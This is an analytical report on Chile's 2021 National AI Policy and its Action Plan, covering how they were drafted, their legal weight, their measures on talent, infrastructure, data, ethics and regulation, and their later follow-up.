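# Chile's 2021 National AI Policy and Action Plan

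## How the Policy was made and how it is organised

The Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial (the Policy) is Chile's first national policy on artificial intelligence (AI). President Sebastián Piñera's government launched it in October 2021 with a ten-year horizon, together with a separate Action Plan that lists about 185 measures and the bodies assigned to carry them out. The Ministry of Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation (MinCiencia) wrote both documents. They cover the training of specialists, networks and computing, data, research, the use of AI in companies and the state, and the ethical and legal questions raised by that use. The Policy states the government's intentions, and it imposes no duties or penalties on the companies that build or sell AI.

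The Policy's full text is part of Supreme Decree 20, published in Chile's official gazette, the Diario Oficial, as *Aprueba Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021). The Policy uses the definition of AI from the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that includes Chile. It defines AI as a computer system that can, for objectives that humans define, make predictions and recommendations or take decisions that influence real or virtual environments.

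### Origins in 2019

Law 21.105 created MinCiencia to coordinate the state's policies on research and technology (Diario Oficial, 2018), and the ministry formally began operating on 1 October 2019 (Diario Constitucional, 2020). Work on AI had started earlier, in the first half of 2019, when the ministry's team, the Ministry of Economy and the ministry that serves the presidency compared other countries' published AI strategies. They also looked for AI projects within the Chilean state and found more than 30, some still in design and some already running. MinCiencia took the results to Piñera, who ordered a national policy and an action plan in August 2019.

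The Senate was also working towards an AI strategy. In September its committee on future challenges, led by Senator Guido Girardi, gave Piñera the report *Inteligencia Artificial para Chile* (Senado de Chile, 2019), whose subtitle refers to the urgency of developing a strategy. About a hundred experts had worked on the report for seven months, according to *Comisión Futuro propone estrategia de inteligencia artificial para Chile*, published by the research centre AC3E.

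Chile drew up the Policy partly out of fear of missing out on AI. The Policy's introduction cites an estimate by the consultancy PwC that Latin America and the Caribbean would receive only 5.4% of the growth in world output due to AI. It also cites a 2020 index of governments' readiness for AI that ranked Uruguay 42nd and Chile 47th, the two highest places in Latin America. The Policy also complains that the region had little part in writing the ethical principles meant to guide AI worldwide.

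### Drafting, and a delay of a year and a half

In September 2019 MinCiencia convened a committee of ten experts, later adding two academics who had led the Senate's report. Ten of the twelve held university posts, most of them in computing or engineering. The other two were a data scientist at Airbnb and Aisén Etcheverry, who directed the state's research funding agency. An interministerial team worked alongside them and by the end included twelve ministries, four public agencies and the judiciary. Andrea Rodríguez, a computer scientist on the committee, reports in *Hacia una política chilena de inteligencia artificial, nacida en contexto de pandemia* that a group under MinCiencia coordinated the work and wrote the text, while the experts supplied ideas and reviewed it.

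The government first planned to launch the Policy in April 2020, then postponed it to early 2021 and missed that date too. *AI National Policy* (2025), an entry in the OECD's database of AI policies, attributes the postponement to the mass protests and riots that began in October 2019 and to COVID-19. It also says the delay made a broad participation process possible.

MinCiencia began the process by publishing a tentative table of contents and inviting anyone to contribute. More than 1,300 people responded and met in 70 discussion groups they organised themselves. Another 400 people took part in 69 working groups across every region of the country. MinCiencia also ran 15 webinars on AI, which according to the decree drew more than 5,300 people.

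The decree's opening recitals put the number of participants at more than 8,000, while the ministry's report on the later consultation puts it at more than 7,000. A designed edition of the Policy, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2023), gives webinar attendance as 5,300 on one page and 6,600 on another, which probably explains the gap. The lower figure brings the total to 7,000 and the higher one to 8,300. Webinar attendance makes up at least three quarters of either total and may count some people more than once. MinCiencia described the webinars and working groups as places where people both learned about AI and shaped the Policy. The groups that met to discuss the text drew 1,700 people, far fewer than either total but still a respectable turnout for a document of this kind.

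### What the public consultation changed

The second stage was an online consultation, open from 15 December 2020 to 27 January 2021, on a complete draft also titled *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*. It drew 209 responses. The Ministerio de Ciencia's report on the results, *Consulta Pública de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), shows that the respondents were a narrow group: 71% were men, 59% had a master's degree or a doctorate, and half lived in the Santiago region. Three of the country's regions had no respondents. Between 81% and 91% of respondents agreed or strongly agreed with the general objective and with each of the principles. MinCiencia therefore had little reason in these ratings to change the draft, and the pressure for change came from the written comments.

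The text changed between the draft and the decree, in places substantially. Ministries and experts commented during the same months, so comparing the two versions cannot always show who prompted an edit.

The general objective changed most clearly between the draft and the decree. In the draft, it was to empower the country to use and develop AI systems while encouraging debate on their ethical dilemmas and their regulatory, social and economic consequences. In the decree, it is to place Chile at the forefront of AI and of global collaboration on it, with a research and innovation ecosystem that builds new capacities in business, universities and the state. These capacities are to be guided by principles of "opportunity and responsibility", contribute to sustainable development and improve the quality of life. The new objective omits debate about ethics and adds Chile's standing in the world,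 which makes the revision more substantial than the Ministerio de Ciencia report suggests. The report treats it mainly as a matter of presentation, in which a separate mission and vision were merged. The OECD's database still gives empowerment as the objective.

The draft had six principles and the decree has four. "Safe AI" and "AI in society" are no longer separate principles. The parts of "Safe AI" on transparency, explainability and the treatment of biased data moved to the principle of inclusive AI. The parts on data security and the assessment of risks and vulnerabilities moved to the first principle, whose title was expanded to include human rights and security. The report says that both of the dropped principles went into inclusive AI, which is only partly true of "Safe AI". The draft also asked for cybersecurity measures to protect the confidentiality and integrity of data and algorithms,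 but the decree only requires that both be secure. The principle of inclusive AI now explicitly mentions sexual diversity, indigenous peoples and people with disabilities.

Respondents more directly influenced the order of the first axis. The draft put technological infrastructure ahead of developing talent, and some respondents objected that this seemed to value equipment over people. MinCiencia reversed the order, arguing that trained people would let Chile supply solutions before it consumed other countries' technology. It also added objectives, including AI training for all workers and regular exercises to anticipate which skills the country would need.

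The report does not comment on two deletions from the draft. The draft's introduction distinguished narrow AI, which solves a specific problem, from general AI, which would match the versatility of the human mind and which the draft called distant or hypothetical. The decree's introduction omits this distinction. The draft also promised "a governance" that would allow the Policy to be updated properly. The matching passage of the decree omits this promise and changes the end date from 2030 to 2031.

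### Dates, legal force and the governing committee

The decree for the Policy, Decree 20, is dated 20 September 2021 and signed by Piñera and his science minister, Andrés Couve. Couve presented the Policy to the public on 28 October at the Cerro Calán observatory in Santiago. *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial*, a set of slides by the expert committee member María Paz Hermosilla, gives that date, as does El Mercurio's *Chile da a conocer su primera política de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), published that morning. *Chile presenta su primera Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (2021), a client alert from the law firm Carey, gives 27 October, which looks like a mistake. The Diario Oficial published the decree on 3 December.

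A supreme decree is an order that the President issues and a minister countersigns. It ranks below a statute. It can give direction to ministries, which already answer to the President, but it cannot amend a law or approve spending, since both need Congress. A later President can also replace it with another decree, as Gabriel Boric's government did with the 2024 update, published in January 2025 (Diario Oficial, 2025).

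Law 21.105 requires Chile to have a general science policy, which the President approves by supreme decree, but no statute required an AI policy. The first science policy, issued in 2020, had a chapter on the future that called for a policy and an action plan on AI. Decree 20, which approved the AI policy, is based on that law and the 2020 policy. The AI policy mostly uses phrases such as "we will promote" and "we will encourage", so a court or an auditor would have very little to enforce.

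The decree has only one article, although it is labelled "first". It approves the Policy and reproduces it in full, but does not set a review date, require a progress report or assign responsibility for results. After the Policy's glossary and bibliography, the decree ends with the customary order for registration, legal review and publication, and the signatures. It describes the Action Plan as a companion document but does not approve it, so MinCiencia could presumably revise the list of measures without going back to the President.

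The only governance arrangements are in the preamble. On 24 June 2021 the Interministerial Committee for Science, Technology, Knowledge and Innovation met, heard how the drafting had gone, and agreed to propose the Policy to the President and take charge of its execution. The committee was a standing body under Law 21.105, separate from the larger team that had helped with the drafting. A later Ministerio de Ciencia document lists the ministers of Economy, Education and Finance among its members. The choice made some sense, since Finance controls the budget and Education would have to run many of the school measures. But the committee was already responsible for all science policy, and the decree gave it no new powers or staff for AI. Juan Velásquez, another of the experts, told El Mercurio on the day of the launch that the work would come to nothing without a budget and a minister or, preferably,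 the President to lead it.

### The objective, the principles and the axes

Four principles are meant to run through everything in the Policy.

- **Wellbeing, human rights and security.** AI should improve people's lives, with unrestricted respect for human rights. Algorithms and training data must be secure. Risk assessments should catch data that could lead to arbitrary discrimination, and the state should protect critical algorithms whose compromise could endanger national security.
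- **Sustainable development.** AI should help an emerging economy to diversify and its industries to produce more, with attention to social and environmental effects.
- **Inclusive AI.** Developers should know the biases in their data and treat them. AI must not discriminate on the basis of protected categories, and its development should take account of gender, of historically excluded groups and of children. The public as well as experts should deliberate on it, and regions should have strategies of their own.
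- **Globalised and evolving AI.** Chile should take part in international forums and keep its actions in line with the agreements it signs, while following a path that need not be that of the northern hemisphere.

The fourth principle mentions one agreement by name, the OECD AI Principles, which the Policy calls the first international standard in the field. The five OECD principles are inclusive growth, sustainable development and wellbeing; human-centred values and fairness; transparency and explainability; robustness, security and safety; and accountability. The first four have recognisable counterparts in the Chilean text, but none of Chile's four principles corresponds to accountability, the idea that someone must answer for what an AI system does. The OECD also recommends five lines of government action, such as investing in research and preparing for changes in the labour market, and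 most of these reappear in the body of the Policy.

The body of the Policy has three parts, called axes (*ejes*). The drafters based this structure on their comparison of foreign strategies. The first axis, enabling factors, covers talent, technological infrastructure and data, without which AI cannot exist in a country. The second, development and adoption, deals with those who create, supply and use AI: universities, the state, companies and civil society. The third covers ethics, legal and regulatory aspects, and socioeconomic impacts, from consumer protection and intellectual property to jobs, cybersecurity and gender. The drafters admitted that it was probably the most mixed of the three. According to a footnote, the numbering implies no order of priority.

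### From objective to initiative

The Policy divides each axis into specific objectives and each objective into priority actions, 70 in all. The Ministerio de Ciencia's *Plan de Acción Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial* (the Action Plan) adds numbered initiatives under each priority action and gives each initiative's purpose, responsible body, status and start year.

For example, Objective 1.1.1 is to teach school pupils to use, develop and understand AI. One of its priority actions is to produce educational resources, and the first initiative under that action is an online platform called "AI and the School". The plan assigns the platform to the Ministry of Education and MinCiencia from 2022 and lists its status as "recommendation".

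The plan uses four status labels, which stand for very different degrees of commitment. A *recommendation* is a proposal from people who took part in making the Policy, which the body responsible for carrying it out has not confirmed. So the Ministry of Education's name beside the school platform does not mean that the ministry had agreed to build one. *Confirmed* means that the responsible body has accepted the task. *In progress* means that work is already under way, and that work can be older than the Policy. A programme to teach computational thinking in schools, for example, has this label and a start year of 2019. *Completed* applies to anything carried out since 2020, including a working group on AI in technical education that MinCiencia had convened before the plan existed. At the launch, Couve told El Mercurio that some initiatives were recommendations and others were already under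 way, but he did not mention that recommendations made up more than half of the list, by Hermosilla's count.

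## Talent, infrastructure, data and adoption: the first two axes

The first axis, on talent, infrastructure and data, contains 65 of the Action Plan's initiatives, and the second, on development and adoption, contains 48. Several of the largest, such as the tenders for 5G mobile networks, were programmes that other bodies had already begun for their own reasons. It is therefore hard to say how much of Chile's later progress was due to the Policy.

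The 2024 update, the Ministerio de Ciencia's *Aprueba actualización de la “Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial”* (2025), gives the fullest account of that progress. It relies heavily on the Latin American AI Index, a 2023 ranking by Chile's National Centre for Artificial Intelligence (CENIA) that put Chile first in the region. CENIA is not neutral, since the update lists CENIA's own creation among the achievements since 2021.

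### Talent

The Policy's case for training more people starts with an estimate by Talento Digital, a public-private training programme, that Chile was short of about 65,000 digital professionals a year. The text in the Diario Oficial adds that only one worker in a thousand did research and development, an eighth of the OECD average. These figures cover all digital work and all research, so they don't show how many AI specialists the country lacked. MinCiencia proposed a register of demand for such specialists, but the Action Plan only recommended it.

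For schools, the Policy promised teaching materials, a revised curriculum, teacher training, and projects and competitions for pupils. The plan would have brought computational thinking into the curriculum from preschool onwards. It also proposed changing the General Education Law so that technology professionals could teach temporarily where a school had no qualified teacher. Of the ten school initiatives, only the existing computational thinking programme was in progress, and the other nine were recommendations.

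Technical colleges mattered because they enrolled 44% of undergraduates in 2017 and could change their courses faster than universities. The working group that MinCiencia had convened for them designed a pilot course to introduce AI to students in every subject. Corfo, the state development agency, was running Python programming courses for people already in work. MinCiencia also counted Corfo's e-commerce courses for small businesses as an AI initiative, although their connection to AI is weak.

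The measures for researchers were more concrete. In 2020 the state had reserved some of its overseas doctoral grants for students of AI and related technology. The plan listed this pilot as in progress, although MinCiencia had not yet decided how to continue it. The ministry was also reviewing what grant holders owe the state in return, so that building international networks or starting companies might count. The plan lists a scheme to place doctoral students in technology companies twice, once as in progress and once, among the submarine cable measures, as a recommendation.

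By 2024 Chile had the first doctoral programme in AI in Latin America, and the state had directed doctoral grants towards the field. Chile scored above the regional average for professional training in AI in CENIA's index. Schools had changed less. According to the index, the education system included digital literacy but nothing specific to AI. The update proposes almost the same four lines of work for schools as the 2021 text, which suggests that little of the original list had been carried out.

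### Infrastructure

Chile's networks were good by Latin American standards. More than 82% of the population had internet access, but only 57% of homes had a residential connection, and much of the country outside the cities had too little connectivity to develop or use AI. The Policy nevertheless aimed to make Chile a global hub for the southern hemisphere, with infrastructure at the forefront of AI.

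Most of the firm measures concerned connectivity. The telecommunications authority was running four tenders for 5G spectrum. It was also subsidising companies to build a national fibre network of about 9,000 kilometres through 186 municipalities, and had awarded five of the network's six zones. A separate tender for the far south was also in progress.

The plan's most ambitious project was a submarine cable to the Asia-Pacific region. Traffic from South America to Asia had no direct route across the South Pacific, and the cable would make Chile the continent's point of entry. A feasibility study had begun in 2019. In January 2024, Google and Desarrollo País, the state infrastructure company named in the plan, announced a cable called Humboldt that would run from Valparaíso to Sydney via French Polynesia.

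Training AI models also takes a lot of computing power, and here the plan was much weaker. It only recommended attracting foreign providers of computing infrastructure and surveying how much computing Chilean institutions needed. CENIA's index later found that Chile had the fastest internet in Latin America and was rolling out 5G, but lacked high-performance computing for AI under its own control. The 2024 update adds a separate objective on high-performance computing. It also lowers the ambition from a global hub for the southern hemisphere to a regional one.

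### The natural laboratories

The Policy argued for building AI infrastructure in Chile, despite its small and distant economy, because the country has "natural laboratories", places whose geography gives science done there an advantage. The clear skies over the northern desert suit telescopes, and the long coast, the southern ice and the access to Antarctica suit research on oceans and climate.

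The argument is that these places could attract investment. Instruments there collect data that nobody can collect elsewhere, and storing and analysing it takes computing power and trained people. If Chile pools this demand, the total may be large enough to attract global suppliers of computing infrastructure. The skills and equipment can then serve other industries.

The Data Observatory, a foundation backed by MinCiencia and the Ministry of Economy, had been in progress since 2019. It was to act as an intermediary between producers of very large public datasets and those who could use them, starting with fields such as astronomy. A Climate Change Observatory, in progress since 2021, would do similar work with data on oceans and ice.

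The argument is sound on collecting data, because telescopes have to be built where the sky is good, but it is weaker on processing. A research team abroad can copy Chilean observations and analyse them on its own machines, and the fast international cables also proposed in the Policy make this easier. Unique data alone would not secure the investment, so Chile would also have to offer cheap power, skilled people or good terms. The infrastructure and data chapters of the 2024 update do not name the natural laboratories or the Data Observatory, and refer only to the country's "comparative advantages".

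### State data and the data protection law

The state holds large amounts of data that researchers and companies could use. Chile had a central portal for open data, but public bodies used it only partially and sporadically. MinCiencia recommended setting them performance targets for publishing data, giving researchers controlled access to sensitive records, and considering tax benefits for companies that opened their data to smaller firms. Common standards to let agencies exchange data were in progress, as part of a law on the state's digital transformation. CENIA's index found in 2023 that Chile made plenty of data available but that few people used it and it had little effect, so publishing more would not by itself solve the problem.

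The Policy promised to push forward a pending reform of personal data law that would take account of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, both to protect privacy and to give companies legal certainty. The matching initiative was to put the bill, then still in the first chamber of Congress, under "immediate discussion", the fastest legislative timetable. The plan assigned this to the Presidency, the Ministry of Finance and MinCiencia as a recommendation, although the President decides which bills receive this urgency and could have granted it directly.

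The reform became Law 21.719 in December 2024, after Piñera had left office. It creates a data protection agency and was due to take effect on 1 December 2026. The agency should have been operating by 1 June of that year, but Marusic (2026) reported in *La difícil implementación de la ley de protección de datos personales* that it still did not exist in August. Associations of large companies used its absence to argue for a delay, saying they could not know how the rules would apply.

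Congress agreed to the delay in November, about two weeks before the law was to start. The new date is 15 October 2027, according to 24 Horas' *La ley se posterga, pero los riesgos siguen* (2026). The bill also brings forward the appointment of the agency's council, and the government expects the agency to explain before the new date how it will apply the law, according to El Mostrador's *Cámara aprueba postergar Ley de Protección de Datos Personales* (2026). At an earlier stage, the bill left the law's substantive duties unchanged, according to the Senado de Chile's *Protección de datos personales* (2026). If the new date holds, those duties will begin six years after the Policy was launched.

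### Research and business

The second axis starts from how little AI Chile and its neighbours produced or used. Latin America and the Caribbean accounted for less than 5% of the world's AI publications, less than 2% of citations and less than 1% of patents. Within Chile, a Ministry of Economy survey found that 2.2% of firms used data analysis. The Policy also cites an exploratory survey by the Chilean-American Chamber of Commerce and a university, in which 78% of firms did not use their data to make decisions, leaving 22% that did, ten times the ministry's figure. The surveys probably covered different kinds of firm and asked different questions, and neither measured the use of AI. The Policy acknowledges that Chile had no baseline for AI use, and the axis's first objective was to create one. Work was under way to add questions on AI to the national technology survey.

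For research, the plan proposed more funding, postdoctoral posts and a Millennium Institute for AI, named after a state programme that funds research centres. It also addressed a complaint that Chile's accreditation and grant bodies put computer scientists at a disadvantage by judging them on criteria that did not match how their discipline works internationally. MinCiencia was already discussing new criteria with the accreditation commission.

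By 2024 the state had created CENIA and a smaller Millennium centre on AI. CENIA's index placed Chilean AI research among the best in the region, but Chile was weak in patents and open-source software. The Ministerio de Ciencia acknowledged in the update that private spending on research had stagnated or fallen over the previous decade, so the hoped-for link between universities and industry had not formed on a large scale.

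The Action Plan included coaching for start-ups, meetings with investors and help finding new markets, but nearly all of these measures were only recommendations. The confirmed measures included a venture capital bill, a Corfo technology programme on AI and support for small firms adopting AI. According to the Policy, adoption was slow partly because executives knew little about AI, and either ignored it or felt obliged to buy systems they didn't need and couldn't manage safely. The Plan proposed courses for senior managers and trade associations, but the Ministry of Labour, which shared responsibility for the courses with MinCiencia, had not confirmed that it would take part.

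The 2024 update describes AI adoption in Chile as above the regional average but still "low" in both business and government, which is possible in a region where few firms use AI. The update also notes that reliable figures remained scarce three years after the Policy had promised to produce them.

### The state as user and buyer

Public agencies, like companies, bought systems without understanding them. According to the Policy, the risk was greater for agencies because a badly used system could harm the people the state serves. MinCiencia proposed training for officials, which was in progress with the Inter-American Development Bank. It also proposed management targets to encourage agencies to use AI. Another project under way was a tool to estimate in real time whether the national electricity grid would remain stable after a disturbance.

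Nobody had a full list of the AI systems the state was using, so the plan recommended a census of them from 2022, with the results published through an AI observatory. The census would have helped agencies copy one another's successes, and any later safeguards on state algorithms would also need such a list.

The Policy came closest to industrial policy in its proposals for public purchasing. It recommended changing purchasing rules to make it easier for the state to buy AI, and studying subsidies for buying Chilean AI. Incentives would favour systems developed in Chile. Local start-ups would gain a large first customer, and agencies would get products designed for Chilean conditions. The Policy does not discuss the risk that an agency might pay more for a local system or get a worse one. The update keeps the modernisation of purchasing but leaves out the preference for national systems.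 It also calls for ethical and transparency requirements in public purchases.

### Climate and the electricity forecast

The last objective of the second axis was to use AI against climate change. The environmental regulator was already building a system to monitor compliance remotely and send automatic alerts when its data indicated a problem. MinCiencia also wanted AI systems to waste less energy. It recommended guidance on "green AI" and a review of the environmental assessment rules to account for the efficiency of computing systems.

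The Policy justifies these measures by stating that the computing power used to train algorithms had been doubling within months, and that training would therefore take half of the world's electricity by 2030. It attributes this 2020 estimate to INRIA, France's national institute for digital research.

Figures from the International Energy Agency (IEA) show that this was far off. Data centres of every kind used 485 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity in 2025 and are projected to use about 950 TWh in 2030, around 3% of world demand, according to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*. A newer IEA scenario, reported in Euronews' *Data centre energy demand could double by 2030, IEA warns* (2026), puts the 2030 figure at roughly 1,000 TWh. The IEA expects the world to use 33,600 TWh in 2030, according to Down To Earth's *Global electricity demand set to surge through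 2030*. Half of that is 16,800 TWh, about 17 times the newer projection for all data centres. Training is only part of what data centres do, so the real error is even larger.

The forecast seems to have extended a short period of exponential growth for another decade. Electricity use grows more slowly than computing power because hardware and software become more efficient. The IEA estimates that the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold each year. Shortages of chips, grid connections and capital also slow construction. The concern behind the forecast was still reasonable, since consumption by data centres built for AI rose 50% in 2025 and the IEA expects it to triple by 2030.

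The drafters probably did not take the number seriously. A country that expected algorithms to use half of all electricity, and still wanted to be a hub for algorithms, would have needed a plan to supply the power, but the Policy's infrastructure chapter does not mention electricity supply. The 2024 update drops the forecast and says only that AI needs large amounts of energy.

### The dispute over data centres

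Data centres can strain local grids even if they use only a small share of the world's electricity, because they cluster together and companies build them faster than grids can expand. Chile had 15 data centres by the time of the 2024 update, and local opposition had reached the courts.

The best-known case is a data centre that Google planned in Cerrillos, a district of Santiago. Residents objected to how much groundwater it would use for cooling during a long drought. In February 2024 an environmental court partly reversed the project's permit and required the authorities to consider the effect of climate change on the aquifer. In September Google announced that it would restart the application with an air-cooled design, which saves water but usually uses more electricity.

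The government's response in the update is mostly about energy. It argues that Chile's solar and wind power make the country well placed to host AI sustainably, and it promises ways to assess and prevent the infrastructure's environmental impact. The chapter on the environment calls for projects that consume few resources but does not mention data centres' water use, the main objection in Cerrillos.

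## Ethics, regulation and risk: the third axis

The third axis deals with the harm AI systems can do to people and the rules that might prevent it. Its six chapters cover ethics, work, consumers, intellectual property, cybersecurity and gender, and the Action Plan sets out 71 initiatives for them. Commitments were much firmer in some chapters than in others. Public bodies had agreed to carry out all 19 measures on intellectual property and culture, but most of the measures for checking an algorithm before it harmed someone had no public body committed to them.

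### What the drafters counted as a risk

The ethics chapter starts from fundamental rights. According to the text in the Diario Oficial, some uses of AI endanger dignity, privacy, freedom of expression and protection from arbitrary discrimination. Algorithms and databases can contain and amplify biases. Governments or companies can misuse surveillance systems that recognise people by their faces or other physical traits. Privacy and explainability have to be balanced against efficiency. Self-driving cars raise moral dilemmas in fatal accidents and are open to cyberattack. Machines may also take over jobs, although the policy forecasts that many more new roles will appear.

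The National AI Policy argues that ethical answers depend partly on local culture, so Chile cannot simply import them. It cites a review of 84 AI ethics guidelines, none of which came from Latin America or Africa. This gap is a good reason for Chile to join the international debate, but the chapter names no Chilean value that would lead to a different rule from the European or American ones. MinCiencia left that to a study of local attitudes, confirmed for 2022, with the consultancy EY and the Universidad Católica.

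### Safety, security and the word *seguridad*

Spanish uses one word, *seguridad*, for both safety and security. Safety means that a system does not cause harm by malfunctioning or behaving unexpectedly, and security means that attackers cannot break into it or misuse it. In the Policy, the word nearly always means security. In the first principle, for example, it refers to the security of data and algorithms and to national security. The ethics chapter calls for "uso seguro y confiable" of AI, which could mean safe and reliable use, but the reforms it singles out are to privacy and computer crime laws.

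The Policy comes closest to discussing safety in the technical sense when its cybersecurity chapter warns, in one sentence, that vulnerabilities in AI systems could have unwanted effects and lead to incorrect actions. The glossary defines malware, bias and encryption, but has no entry for safety, risk or critical application. It defines "sandbox" only as an isolated computing environment, not in the sense of the regulatory sandboxes that the Policy proposes.

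The Diario Oficial text contains nothing about people losing control of an AI system, advanced systems pursuing goals their makers did not intend, or AI helping someone build a biological or chemical weapon. It mentions accidents only in connection with self-driving cars. Two passages promise regular exercises to anticipate "risky scenarios", but they describe no such scenarios, and the proposed responses are to train people and invest in infrastructure.

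Few governments wrote about such dangers in 2021, although Britain's national AI strategy, published a month before the Policy's launch, mentioned the long-term risk from general AI. The omission matters more because the Policy was meant to last until 2031 without a scheduled review.

### Cybersecurity and defence

The National AI Policy warns that a cyberattack could do as much damage as an armed attack, and even more if automated systems were used in war. It also presents AI as useful to national cyberdefence, for self-defence, deterrence and crisis management. It describes as an advantage that AI could detect intrusions, fraud and malware faster and with less human intervention. It recommends that organisations have teams trained in attack as well as defence.

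The chapter does not discuss when a person should have to approve an automated response, and it does not mention autonomous weapons. This is a serious gap, since the drafters themselves had raised the military use of AI.

The Ministerio de Ciencia listed three of the chapter's nine initiatives as confirmed: adding AI to the next national cybersecurity policy, supporting a framework law on cybersecurity, and setting up international working groups. Training, research and guidance on using AI against attacks on state systems were only recommendations. The initiative to give the ministry a seat on the interministerial cybersecurity committee has the wrong description, apparently copied from the training initiative.

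Congress passed the two laws that the Policy had promised to support. A new computer crime law came in 2022, and the cybersecurity framework law, Law 21.663, in April 2024. The framework law created a National Cybersecurity Agency, which began operating in January 2025. Providers of essential services must manage their cyber risks and report serious incidents, and the agency can fine them. These are the firmest rules to come from any subject in the third axis, but they cover AI only as part of an organisation's networks and computer systems. The Policy probably had little to do with them, since Chile had had a separate cybersecurity policy since 2017.

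### Work, consumers, intellectual property and gender

The chapter on work gives two very different sets of estimates for automation. By some estimates, Chile has one of the highest average probabilities of automation in the OECD, with between 42% and 52% of occupations affected. In a 2018 study, PwC expected successive waves of automation to affect 1% of jobs in the early 2020s, 13% towards the end of the decade and 28% by the end of the 2030s.

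The figures probably measure different things. The first range seems to describe how much existing work machines could do, without saying when, while PwC tried to predict the pace of change. The Policy doesn't explain the difference or give a source for the higher range. It is also inconsistent about who is most at risk, saying in one passage that the least skilled are more exposed and in another that they are not necessarily so but may find it hard to retrain. The Policy notes that losing a job is especially harmful in Chile because social protection is tied to employment.

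The Ministry of Labour was responsible for all 13 measures on work and had confirmed only one, a system that would use AI to suggest new occupations to displaced workers. The recommendations included financial support for workers between jobs and a requirement for companies that automate to help retrain their staff instead of simply dismissing them.

The consumer chapter promised that shoppers would learn when a company was using AI, what it was doing with their data and how it had reached a decision such as refusing a service. The explanation was to be clear to someone with no technical knowledge. SERNAC, the consumer protection agency, issued a circular on good practice in January 2022. Such circulars explain how SERNAC interprets the law but do not create new duties for companies.

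On intellectual property, the policy reports a broad consensus that a machine cannot own rights. It leaves open which AI systems an inventor could patent, and acknowledges that nobody knew whether Chile's rules helped or hindered AI. Only its remarks on database protection touch, indirectly, on whether developers may train models on protected works without permission. The patent office and the culture ministry had confirmed every measure in the intellectual property chapter, probably because most were meetings, guides, surveys and work on their own data, which needed no new powers.

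The gender chapter cites a finding that 78% of AI professionals worldwide were men. It links biased data and the make-up of development teams to faulty products, such as facial recognition that works less well on women. MinCiencia and the women's ministry proposed measures including quotas and blind assessment of research applications. Of the chapter's 15 initiatives, 14 were recommendations, and the exception was a network for women in technology. The chapter also contains the axis's only proposal for algorithmic audits.

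### Regulation without "over-regulation"

MinCiencia planned first to review existing law to decide what to repeal or update. A working group would then sort AI applications by how critical they were and choose safeguards for each kind, through self-regulation or, where necessary, a bill. In the meantime, public bodies and companies would follow guides to good practice. The Ministry of Economy had confirmed that it would study regulatory sandboxes, in which companies test a technology under supervision and adapted rules, and set them up in strategic sectors. The stated aim was a flexible framework and an ecosystem that was "not over-regulated".

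The Policy also proposed a new public body, but its role is unclear. In the Diario Oficial text, the body sets requirements for responsible AI, promotes good practice and gives technical advice to existing regulators. In the Action Plan, it supervises AI systems throughout their life cycle, with a government ethics committee given as an example. Neither document gives it the power to impose fines. The Ministerio de Ciencia listed only itself as responsible for the initiative and had not confirmed the initiative.

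The case for flexibility was reasonable. Statutes are slow to pass and hard to correct, and the drafters thought legal uncertainty was already discouraging research and investment. A detailed law written in 2021 would also have come before the spread of chatbots. According to María Francisca Labbé's *Política Nacional de Inteligencia Artificial: desafíos para la libertad* (2022), the legal scholar Carlos Araya had recommended self-regulation, safety certification and flexible rules in 2020.

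The argument against relying on voluntary guides is that people harmed by an algorithm cannot enforce them. This matters most when the state uses the algorithm, because a citizen claiming a benefit has no other provider to turn to. The argument for flexibility is also weakest here, because the President can issue and revise instructions to ministries without Congress. The Action Plan suggested a presidential instruction as one way to encourage ethical use, but only as a recommendation.

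### An example: ranking benefit applicants

Suppose a public agency buys a system to rank applicants for a benefit. The supplier trains it on past decisions, in which officials tended to favour people with formal jobs. The system learns the same preference and ranks people with informal work, many of them women, near the bottom. Seven initiatives in the Ministerio de Ciencia plan are relevant to this case.

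| Initiative | What it would do | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 116 | Set up a working group to define critical applications and how to safeguard them | Confirmed | 2021 |
| 121 | Create incentives for ethical use and decide which systems need evaluation before and after use | Recommendation | 2022 |
| 120 | Provide pilots, training and guides for designing and buying automated decision systems | In progress | 2020 |
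| 183 | Require ways to review decisions, with gender and equity criteria, when the state buys AI | Recommendation | 2022–2025 |
| 184 | Set requirements for audits and impact assessments of critical applications | Recommendation | 2022 |
| 124 | Write standards on unwanted bias and algorithmic transparency | Recommendation | 2022 |
| 119 | Create a body able to supervise AI systems throughout their life cycle | Recommendation | 2021 |

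The agency could have expected some help from initiative 120 with the purchase, but the measures that might have obliged it to look for the bias were only recommendations. Audits under initiative 184 would apply only to critical applications, so the agency would first need the criteria from initiative 116, which provided for a working group but set no deadline for its results. Even then, MinCiencia and the women's ministry were considering starting with self-regulation, which could have left the agency to check itself.

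A rejected applicant would still have had rights, because Chilean administrative law already required agencies to give reasons for their decisions and allowed people to challenge them. But a successful challenge corrects one decision and may leave the ranking system unchanged. The Policy called for clear and timely information about the state's algorithms and their data, which could have helped applicants spot a pattern, but the standards for providing that information were only recommendations.

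Initiative 120 produced the most practical results. GobLab, a public innovation laboratory at Universidad Adolfo Ibáñez, worked on it with funding from the Inter-American Development Bank. María Paz Hermosilla, one of the Policy's twelve experts, directs the laboratory. GobLab developed a form for describing an algorithm to the public, a tool for measuring bias and a method for assessing an algorithm's impact. It also worked with ChileCompra, the state purchasing agency, on standard tender terms for AI projects. In 2024 the Council for Transparency, which oversees access to public information, issued recommendations on what agencies should publish about their algorithms. An agency buying the ranking system today would have much better guidance than in 2021, but would not have to follow most of it.

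### Labbé's argument about freedom of thought

Labbé, a law researcher at Universidad del Desarrollo, welcomed the Policy as a first step but thought it did too little to protect human freedom. Drawing on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which describes people as endowed with reason and conscience, she locates human dignity in those two faculties. AI systems increasingly reason and make decisions without people. She argues that if they come to think in our place, human freedom will shrink to almost nothing.

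She therefore wants new rights, preferably in the constitution: access to a free and good-quality internet on equal terms, protection of digital identity, and education for digital life. These rights would be based on an explicit statement that both the state and AI serve the human person.

The argument skips a step, because a machine's ability to reason does not by itself stop people from reasoning. For people to lose freedom of thought, they would have to become so dependent on AI that they stopped judging for themselves, or someone would have to use it to manipulate them. Either could happen, but Labbé gives no cases or evidence. She also states in a footnote that the Policy's actions are outside the scope of her article, so she cannot show that they would fail to protect people.

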